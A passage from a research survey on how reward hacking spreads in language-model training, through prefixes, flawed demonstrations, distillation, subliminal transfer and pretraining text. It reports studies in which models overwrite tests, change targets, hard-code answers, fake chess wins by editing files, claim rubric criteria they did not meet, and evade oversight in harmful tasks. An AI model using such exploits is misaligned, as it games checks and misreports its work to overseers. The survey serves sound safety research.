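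The agents also needed to keep the skills they had learned by imitation, so training penalised them for moving away from the imitation policy, as measured by KL divergence. Without this penalty, the third agent stalled after 100,000 games and obtained only the first few items, probably because it forgot later skills while learning the earlier ones. The penalty kept rarely used behaviour likely enough to appear until a reward could reinforce it.

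These agents got a reward at every stage and learned only legitimate play. The same training would help less with learning an exploit whose first steps earn no reward.

### Finishing a solution that someone else began

A language model is easy to restart, since its situation is just the text so far. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, used this to train models on hard maths problems. They selected 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all of 512 attempts. Their method, PrefixRL, has three steps:

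1. Sample from the model until it has produced one correct solution to each problem.
2. Cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and append each opening part, or *prefix*, to the problem.
3. Run on-policy reinforcement learning on the 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 original ones, ignoring the prefix when computing the gradient.

The prefix helps because ordinary training learns nothing from a problem when every response in a group fails. Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy stays near zero as the prefix gets longer, then jumps once the prefix includes a key step, such as the lemma that solves the problem. If a policy takes the key step once in 10,000 attempts and then finishes correctly 10% of the time, it solves the original problem once in 100,000 attempts. When the prefix includes the key step, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing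 at least one success.

Setlur and colleagues prove that changing the starting points does not change which policy is best, provided that every stored solution earns the full reward and the network can represent a policy that writes exactly those solutions. Such a policy earns the full reward on the original problems and also completes every prefix correctly, so it maximises both parts of the training objective at once. Any policy that maximises their sum must therefore also maximise the ordinary objective.

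In this theorem, a solution is correct if the checker gives it a reward of 1, so a stored exploit that passes the checker meets the condition as well as an honest solution does. The theorem guarantees that prefixes do not distort the reward that training computes, but it does not guarantee that this reward reflects whether the task was actually solved.

A second theorem bounds how far the trained policy $\bar\pi_T$ falls short of the best one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

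$$\max_{\pi}J(\pi)-J(\bar\pi_T)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}\right).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\mu$ is the policy that generates the stored solutions, $T$ is the number of updates, $N$ is the number of completions the algorithm samples to estimate values, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of value functions it can choose from. The theorem covers a natural policy gradient, which PPO and GRPO approximate, but the experiments used REINFORCE.

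The rarity of success affects this bound only through the KL term. If the stored solutions come from sampling $\pi_0$ until it succeeds, that term is roughly the logarithm of the number of attempts needed. A success rate of one in a thousand gives about 6.9 and one in a million gives about 13.8, so a solution that is a thousand times rarer needs only twice as many updates to keep the bound's first term the same. Finding that solution still takes a thousand times as many samples. PrefixRL moves this exploration from the training run to the collection of solutions, and a developer with logs from earlier models may already have done it.

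With the same total computation, including the initial sampling, PrefixRL ended more than 45 percentage points ahead of the strongest alternative on the Llama model's training problems, tested without prefixes. The alternative was fine-tuning on the stored solutions, then reinforcement learning. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the lead was 30 points. On new problems, the Llama model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025, another maths competition.

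Direct use of the stored solutions went less well. Fine-tuning on them first made the model's responses much less varied, which limits later exploration. Mixing them into reinforcement learning with clipped importance weights made the gradients noisier. Prefixes from the Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own, so the policy doesn't need to be capable of finding the stored solutions itself. (What else a model picks up from another model's outputs is the subject of the next section.)

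Setlur and colleagues also trained models only on prefixed problems and tested them on the originals. Accuracy improved first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix at all. This took more training steps when all the training prefixes were very long. The model did not simply copy the prefixes. On one problem, about 90% of its responses initially used a theorem that many of the prefixes mentioned. During training, it gradually shifted from that theorem to an approach that had appeared in fewer than 2% of responses, and it made the same shift on the unprefixed problem.

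This transfer depends on how related the problems are. In another test, Setlur and colleagues trained the model on one problem with a second problem and its solution in the prompt. When the same strategy solved both, the model reached success rates of 63% on the first and 60% on the second, counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts was correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the first problem alone reached 18%. When the problems were unrelated, including the second problem and its solution gave no advantage.

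These results all concern maths answers, so applying them to exploits is an inference, though a fairly direct one. If a stored coding attempt happens to open the file that contains the tests, a policy that continues from there can discover how to edit it. Back-transfer could then make the policy open the file on fresh prompts. Premise 1 would still describe every update accurately, since the updates make only sampled behaviour and behaviour like it more likely. But the policy would have first sampled the exploit because it started from the stored attempt.

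### Demonstrations that already contain exploits

Many demonstrations are not as clean as the ones discussed so far. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a search that produces its own demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge, which a policy then learns from with Salimans and Chen's restart method. The paper reports that the search found a little-known bug that inflates the score, and that the highest-scoring attempt used it in 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level. The researchers removed those attempts before training the policy.

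If they had left them in, the restart method would probably have taught the agent to exploit the bug. The method moves the starting point back only when the agent matches the demonstrator's score, and an agent that didn't use the bug might never match a score that depended on it. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a search that found another, undocumented bug in the same game. The researchers wrote a detector that recognises the room from the screen image and ends the attempt if a reward arrives under suspicious conditions. In both cases, people had to notice the exploit before they could filter it out.

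Flawed coding demonstrations are harder to recognise. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model that repairs software. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report describes. Many of these may be mistakes rather than deliberate cheating, but imitation learning still trains on them because they passed the tests.

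### Do exploits spread beyond those demonstrated?

The 2024 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo found that supplied examples of mild exploits could raise the rate of other exploits, which may be more worrying than the ones demonstrated. Later studies have tested this with larger and more varied sets of examples.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models and two Qwen models on 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each dialogue, the user sets a task and says how they will grade the answer, for instance by checking for polite phrases, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and a GPT-4o judge removed any with harmful or dishonest answers.

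The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 hacked unfamiliar reward functions, chose graders who were likely to overlook bad work, and wrote reward functions that gave it the maximum score. On all but two of the tests, it scored above both comparison models, one of which had trained on dialogues without hacks. The test least like its training data was a chess game in which the model could run commands on the computer. Cheating required reading the chess program's code, finding a weakness and changing files to fake a win. The model tried to cheat in 94% of games, even without a prompt to hack.

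When the prompt explicitly asked for a hack, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 27% of games before fine-tuning and 8% afterwards. The control model also got worse, so the cause was probably the training on one-turn dialogues in general. The demonstrations made the model more inclined to look for exploits but no better at carrying them out.

Hacking still spread to other exploits when Taylor and colleagues heavily diluted the hacking examples with ordinary dialogues. But they used supervised fine-tuning on easy tasks, and their prompts described the grading method, which real training prompts rarely do. *It's Just a Small Weapon* also reports that gpt-oss-20b often hacks these tasks without any training to do so.

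Another group of researchers tested whether training on harmless hacks leads to harmful ones. They had a language model write 8,993 tasks. Each explains how the reward is calculated, lists the available commands and makes clear that the hack is forbidden. In one task, a drone surveying a burned warehouse earns a point for each hot spot it records, but it can earn more by starting fires with its welding torch and deleting the evidence from its log.

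The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 high-scoring responses to tasks where hacking did only minor harm. Half of these tasks involved some form of oversight. On serious-harm tasks with oversight, the share that the model successfully hacked rose from 28% to 78%. In a second experiment, none of the training tasks had oversight, so the model never saw an example of evading it. Successful hacking on serious-harm tasks that required evasion still rose from 23% to 50%. This second increase was very small in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

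Human reviewers checked 25 of the hackable tasks and found that 22 worked as intended, so flawed tasks cannot explain changes of this size. However, the tasks all share a similar format, and telling the model about its reward may encourage it to play the part of a reward seeker. The starting rate of 28% also matters for the exploration argument, because it means the demonstrations amplified behaviour that was already common. Without any fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked more than half of such tasks.

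EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* comes closer to testing exploits that a model would not find on its own. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether the code really works. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string in a comment. A harder one is to alter the test inputs so that the checker computes its expected outputs from the altered inputs.

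The group first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, however, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two other open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks. Both reliably learned to hack without demonstrations, and the hacking carried over to tasks with a different structure.

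EleutherAI then fine-tuned four models on 371 demonstrations of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still hacked about 25% of the time, and Qwen 3 32B less than 5%. After training, the two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS 20B was much more inclined to use them unasked. A low inclination to hack may also explain why the smaller Qwen models learned so slowly from reinforcement learning, because they rarely tried a hack and so there was little to reward.

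Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. The exceptions included an exploit that EleutherAI calls mock functionality replacement. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability at it only after fine-tuning, although the training set contained no examples of it. This is the most direct evidence here that demonstrations of some exploits can bring a different one into practical support. The evidence is limited because an exploit that never appears in a finite test may still be within practical support.

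## What passes to a model trained on another model's outputs?

Researchers wrote most of those exploit demonstrations on purpose, but in ordinary training exploits can enter the demonstrations unintentionally, because the demonstrator is often another model with its own exploits. *Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs or probabilities of another, the *teacher*. Developers use it to make small models that perform nearly as well as large ones, and to give a model a warm start before reinforcement learning. Distillation is one of the outside sources that premise 3 rules out.

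In the simplest version of distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student trains on them. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the responses, and the teacher supplies its probability for each possible next token.

### The two losses

Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ for the student, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of a response before its $t$-th token. Distillation on the teacher's samples minimises

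$$\mathcal L_{\text{samples}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

This is supervised fine-tuning with the teacher's responses as demonstrations. On-policy distillation minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and is usually a KL divergence. The algorithm treats the sampled text as fixed, and at each position it moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

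The teacher's samples can teach a response that the student would never start, as any supplied example can. For on-policy distillation, the answer depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Take the two-action bandit again, and suppose that the teacher chooses the exploit 90% of the time while the student chooses it one time in a million. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, gives

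$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p(1-p)(0.9-p),$$

and the student's probability of the exploit reaches one half after 8.3 units of time. Distillation on the teacher's samples gives the same equation on average. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$, gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2\Big(\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big),$$

and the same change takes about 33,000 units. The second factor of $p$ has returned because the reverse KL averages over the student's own choices. The bracket, which is about 16 at the start, still makes this much faster than the 500,013 units that the policy gradient needed.

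Even the figure of 33,000 units holds only if the algorithm computes the reverse KL over every possible token. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates it only from the tokens the student wrote. Training then doesn't directly change the probability of an exploit that the student never produces, just as in on-policy reinforcement learning.

The two kinds of distillation also differ on exploits that take several steps. A sample from the teacher contains all the steps. In on-policy distillation, the student learns what the teacher would do at the second step only after taking the first one itself. With the forward KL, the student can still learn the exploit in stages, since it learns to take the first step and then starts to reach the second. But if the teacher uses the exploit only after an opening that neither model is likely to write, the student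 will not learn it through on-policy distillation.

### An exploit in 1.2% of the data

*Countdown-Code* measures how an exploit passes to a student through a teacher's samples. The task is based on a number game in which the model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two Python files. One lists the numbers and the target and leaves a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test that checks the expression. The model returns both files, so it can edit the test or the target as easily as it can fill in the blank.

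Each attempt gets two rewards:

- The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes on the files that the model returned.
- The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers.

An attempt is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. Because arithmetic is easy to check, the researchers could measure hacking exactly without using the true reward in training.

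About 16,000 attempts were collected from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward were kept. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. The prompt contained no instruction to hack, though it did specify that only a passing test would earn a reward. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test to always pass. Filtering on the proxy reward keeps such attempts because they earn it, as in filtered self-training.

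The researchers trained eight open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, rewarding a passing test and correct formatting. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the real task. The researchers then gave the models that had not hacked a warm start on o4-mini's attempts and applied the same reinforcement learning.

The warm-started models began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but most of them started to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the final rate was 96.3% when the model always chose its most likely token and 85.0% when it sampled. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier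 training may explain Llama-3.1-8B's low rate, but they did not test this.

A hacking rate near zero can still be well inside practical support because training samples so many responses. The models wrote eight responses per problem in batches of 32 problems, so 100 steps produced about 25,600 responses. A student with exactly the teacher's hacking rate would have hacked about 300 times in those steps, and each hack would have earned the full reward. Supervised fine-tuning therefore only had to make the exploit slightly likely for reinforcement learning to amplify it.

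Another experiment tested whether the resistant models had seen too few hacks. The researchers built training sets of 2,000 attempts, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest attempts with hacks, and used them to train three models with about 3 billion parameters. The models generally began hacking earlier when the share of hacks was higher.

| Model | Final hacking rate with 5% hacks | With 10% or 20% hacks |
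|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after training on the 5% set than after training on the full set, even though the 5% set contained only 100 hacks and the full set about 190. For this model, the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. The 5% set also contained fewer honest solutions, which may have left the model worse at the real task and so more likely to hack.

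Results for Qwen2.5-3B are partial evidence that a contaminated warm start can also reduce hacking. The model ended up hacking about 60% of the time with reinforcement learning alone, compared with about 19% after a warm start that was 95% honest. The two figures come from different evaluations, but the honest demonstrations may have given the model a better alternative to cheating.

### The teacher's exploit and the student's own

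The warm start also affected which exploit the models used. When the warm-started Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked, it almost always overrode the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead and never modified the test.

One puzzle asks for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. The smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters, tried a few sums, got 175 from the last one, and changed the target to 175. The larger model gave up, left its expression blank and rewrote the test to accept anything. Isolating the effect of the warm start would require training the same model both ways, because these two also differ in size. Still, if the smaller model had often tried overriding the test, reinforcement learning would probably have reinforced that behavior, because it earns the same reward and requires no arithmetic.

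Premise 2 was false for the two models that learned to hack without a warm start, since they found an exploit in their own samples. Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the other six to hack, but they may have hacked occasionally while honest solutions earned rewards much more often. The warm start made one particular exploit likely enough for reinforcement learning to amplify. Premise 3 fails outright here, because the exploit came from another model and the developers' quality filter let it through.

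Checking the warm-start data against the true reward would have caught the hacks. When the researchers removed every hack from that data and retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any version they tried. Real coding tasks rarely have such a check. The researchers also tried penalizing the model during reinforcement learning whenever it tampered with a file. This kept hacking below 20% without harming honest performance, and it requires only comparing the files before and after.

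The hacking that spread to other tasks took a different form. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the trained models hard-coded the answers to visible tests, a hack nobody had demonstrated to them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over all of training. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after the warm start and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. "Behaviour like it" in premise 1 therefore has to cover a general willingness to cheat as well as the specific exploit.

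### Letting the student write

If a teacher's written responses pass its exploits on to the student, training the student only on the teacher's probabilities might avoid the problem. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of distillation, from responses and from probabilities, as warm starts for RL. Its tasks are open-ended questions in health and science, each with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as "explains that the pH of pure water changes with temperature". A language-model judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

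In both versions, the teacher was a larger model that had access to the rubric, which the student could not see. In the ordinary warm start, the student trained on answers the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers and trained to match the teacher's probabilities, using the forward KL over the teacher's 256 most likely tokens. Both students then went through the same reinforcement learning.

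On science questions, the student with the ordinary warm start increasingly claimed to have met the criteria instead of meeting them. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and the judge gave it full marks. The student trained by on-policy distillation wrote out equations and scored 0.648 on the same question.

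At step 600 of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues searched the responses for such phrases, then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, telling it to give no credit for claims alone.

| Warm start | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The judge made this worse over time by accepting claimed answers as real ones. In 41.2% of the groups of eight responses from the first student, all eight got full marks, so the scores in those groups could not train it to prefer real answers to claimed ones.

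Wang and colleagues think that the student learned these claims from the teacher's answers and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. In the ordinary warm start, the teacher had instructions to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. The instruction to maximise the score cannot be the whole cause, because the student found a different exploit in another run that left it out. It wrote outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without giving one. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of the student's responses, and regrading lowered its score from 0.677 to 0.362.

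The difference may also come from exploration. The student from ordinary distillation wrote less varied text before reinforcement learning began, which can make it settle sooner on whatever first earns a high score. The comparison covers only the two warm starts, so it doesn't show whether ordinary distillation introduced the exploits or on-policy distillation removed a tendency the student would have shown anyway. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In Wang and colleagues' overall comparison, an independent judge that required supporting quotations gave their 7-billion-parameter students only slightly different scores on the same benchmark, 0.815 and 0.829.

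### Exploiting the teacher

On-policy distillation has a proxy reward of its own, namely the teacher's probabilities. Cui and colleagues make this explicit. Minimising the reverse KL is the same as maximising the average of $\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ plus a bonus for varied output, so the teacher in effect pays the student for every token that it finds likely. The size of each update is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

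which is larger the more the teacher favours a token relative to the student.

When this signal agrees with quality, the method works much as reinforcement learning does. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths with two different teachers. With one teacher, the student's success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems it could already solve, and with the other it rose on 84.4%. But they found no problem that only the trained student could solve, even after up to 1,024 attempts on disputed problems and a manual check of the working. The original student solved 73 problems, and the trained versions solved 65 and 63. This resembles what Wu and colleagues found for reinforcement learning and fits premise 1.

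With another pair of models, the student collapsed. The teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student the untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| | Responses cut off at the length limit | Responses with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss fell smoothly, as in the successful runs. The teacher's probabilities had favoured long, repetitive responses from the start. When Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's responses by how much the teacher favoured them, the top groups contained the most repetition and almost no correct answers. Teachers with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

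One explanation, from *Mismatch Matters* (2026), is that after a passage has repeated many times, almost any language model predicts that it will continue, so teacher and student make similar predictions for the next token even if neither would have started the loop. Sixteen repetitions in the student's text lowered the measured KL divergence by a factor of 63. The student can therefore score well by writing text that makes the teacher's next token easy to predict.

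A teacher that never uses an exploit can still reward one. The student was already producing repetitive text, easily often enough for training to sample it, and the teacher's signal amplified it. On-policy distillation keeps out responses written by the teacher, but it adds a second reward with its own flaws. Cui and colleagues found that ignoring responses that hit the length limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. A supervised warm start worked better, at 16.4%, because the student then rarely wrote the repetitive text that the teacher favoured. Their experiments cover only small models and maths, but they show that a warm start on written examples can remove an exploit, whereas in *Countdown-Code* a warm start introduced one.

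### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who knew what to look for could see all of these exploits in the text. In *subliminal learning*, however, a student picks up a trait from data unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The student acquired the same preference, although the data never mentioned an animal. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student trained on numbers answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

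Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model, and they offered a theoretical reason. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that both models start with the same parameters, and fine-tuning then changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The inner product of that step with $\Delta$ is

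$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta=\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0 .$$

The step therefore never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the two models started with different parameters, because $\Delta$ then has no particular meaning for the student.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tendency to hack can pass from one model to another through number sequences. Their teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a fixed vector, optimised to make the model cheat at chess, added to its internal activations. It won 90.6% of its games in a chess environment where the model can win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then had this teacher write 100,000 number sequences and trained copies of the unaltered model to match its token probabilities on them.

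Students of teachers with the cheating vector tried to hack in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The original model tried to hack in 10.9%, and students of teachers without the vector did so in at most 7.3%. The 58.3% is an average over three students, which played 64 games each and had rates of 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%. No filter could have removed the hacking from the data, because the data consisted only of numbers and separators.

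The original model already hacked in about one game in ten, so this result shows that a behaviour can be amplified without any sampling or reward, but not that a model can acquire one from outside its practical support. Another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments comes closer to showing that. They trained a teacher to reproduce the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a function that no model could have met in pretraining. The original model gave an answer in the right format for only 3 of 3,000 inputs. A student trained on the teacher's continuations of word lists, with every digit and task-related word removed, got the format right every time. Its answers explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best straight-line fit.

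This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's written text learned the format but nothing about the function. Written samples can pass on other traits, though less efficiently than probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student picked up the habit from 90,000 number sequences when it trained on the teacher's probabilities, but needed 4.5 million when it trained on the sequences alone.

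### How much do shared weights matter?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition on shared initial weights in small models, where they could vary the initial weights and training data separately. They trained many students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and trained controls on sequences from ordinary teachers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than any control did, and how much more likely those students became to name it.

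| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is far above chance, so the teacher and student don't need to share initial weights, but the effect is many times stronger when they are the same model. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, so they may overstate what happens in practice. Larger models show a similar pattern. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the outputs of a Qwen model that had learned to count letters, the Nemotron model's accuracy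 went from 9.8% to 9.5%. A student from the same Qwen model went from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

It is only partly clear what carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random ones that kept only how often each number appeared. These still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. The preference also transferred when they trained all of a model's parameters, which is evidence against the effect depending on LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the model.

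On-policy distillation can also pass on a teacher's preference for an animal. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the training text apart from ordinary prompts, and the researchers screened out any mention of the animal. The preference still passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. At each position, the teacher's probabilities cover every possible token, including the animal's name, so a developer who inspected only the text would miss the signal. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss cut the transfer sharply.

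Subliminal transfer is strongest between models that share a base model. Developers often distil between versions of one model family, and some of these versions share a base model. It is uncertain whether the transfer matters in practice, because real distillation datasets are larger and more varied than those in experiments, and Dubiński and colleagues present their results only as proof that it can happen.

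### Where did the teacher get its exploit?

Distillation shifts the question of exploration from the student to the teacher. The student may never have tried the exploit, but the teacher must have learned it somewhere, whether in its own reinforcement learning, in pretraining or from its own teacher. In o4-mini's case, the experiment does not identify the source.

If developers pass data from one model to the next, practical support depends on every run in the chain. If an exploit has a 9.5% chance of appearing in one run, the chance that it appears in at least one of ten such runs is 63%. To reach the next model's data, the exploit must also become common enough in the run where it appears. But reinforcement learning amplifies the first success at an otherwise unsolved task, and developers tend to keep such samples.

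OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless habit that spread this way. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. Users who had chosen that personality received 2.5% of responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem.

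The habit then spread in two ways. During reinforcement learning, it rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it, although only responses with the prompt earned the reward. OpenAI also reused model-written responses as supervised training data. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins, and others mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used these words more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not run an experiment to separate the effect of the reused data from other causes.

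In response, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid them. OpenAI had noticed the habit only because users and employees complained. The creature words were also unusually easy to filter, since a word search can find them. Finding shortcuts in reasoning takes something closer to the language-model filter of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0.

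On-policy distillation has also become common in large-scale training. Cui and colleagues cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek and the Kimi team, among others. Filtering the teacher's written responses does not stop its preferences from passing to the student in this method, because the student writes the text and the teacher's preferences reach it as probabilities.

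## Is it enough that a model has read about an exploit?

A language model can learn about an exploit from its pretraining text, without any teacher model. That text includes bug reports, documentation for testing software and papers on reward hacking, and it is all off-policy data because people or other programs wrote it. Some of it is code that contains an exploit, and training on such code works much like training on demonstrations. Other texts only describe exploits.

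Training a model to predict a blog post about how a program can stop its own tests early makes the model more likely to write similar posts. It may also make the model more likely to use the exploit in coding tasks, even though the post is not an attempt at one. If so, premise 3, that nothing else in training supplies the exploit, is already false for well-documented exploits before reinforcement learning starts, and premise 2 may be false too.

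### What Turner conceded

In his 2022 essay, Turner considered why an agent early in training would not think something like "putting the rubbish away leads to reward, so I will do that". If it did, the reward would strengthen the thought along with the action, and the agent might come to care about reward. He replied that an agent in a blue room could just as well think that putting the rubbish away leads to a blue wall, and asked why anyone would consider either possibility.

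In a 2025 note on this answer, Turner wrote that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would allow such thoughts early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human ratings "may well reinforce such thoughts". He added that the question is still empirical.

The blue-wall reply suits an agent that starts with random parameters, which has no more reason to think about reward than about walls. A language model has read a great deal about rewards, tests and graders, so it is more likely to think about reward from the start. Turner therefore drops the claim that there is no reason to expect such thoughts early on, but he still holds that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. In a language model, that computation may include reasoning about reward.

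He also doesn't concede anything about a particular distant exploit. A model can reason that its code has to pass the tests and still never overwrite a timer. Reading about an exploit doesn't by itself lead a model to try it, just as reading about the drug on the other side of the world doesn't by itself lead the agent to travel there.

### Knowing an exploit, trying it and repeating it

A model that has read about an exploit will make a habit of using it only if three conditions hold. It has to know the exploit well enough to explain it or use it on request. It has to sample the exploit during training without being asked to. Reward then has to reinforce the exploit. The exploration argument depends on the sampling, because a model can know an exploit and never try it.

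The probability $p$ of sampling an exploit that works is the product of three others:

$$p=c\,k\,e.$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the policy sets out to pass without doing the task, $k$ is the probability that it then chooses this exploit, and $e$ is the probability that its attempt works. Reading about an exploit can raise $k$ and $e$, but neither can exceed 1, so $p$ can never exceed $c$. A model with no inclination to cheat will therefore almost never sample an exploit, even one it knows well. EleutherAI's models showed a gap between finding exploits when asked and using them unasked.

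Ordinary training can be enough for all three steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, can overwrite the function that tests its solutions. The prompt gives the function's name but does not mention the loophole. According to an earlier write-up of the work, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses before training. At 256 responses per step, that is about one attempt every four training steps.

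The model learned to hack in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. At its initial rate of attempts, it would have tried to hack about 20 times by then. Nobody had shown it an exploit or trained it on documents about one, so it presumably got the idea of redefining a function from ordinary Python code. After training, it hacked 79% of the time on test problems, where the function often had a different name.

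### Seventy thousand documents about three exploits

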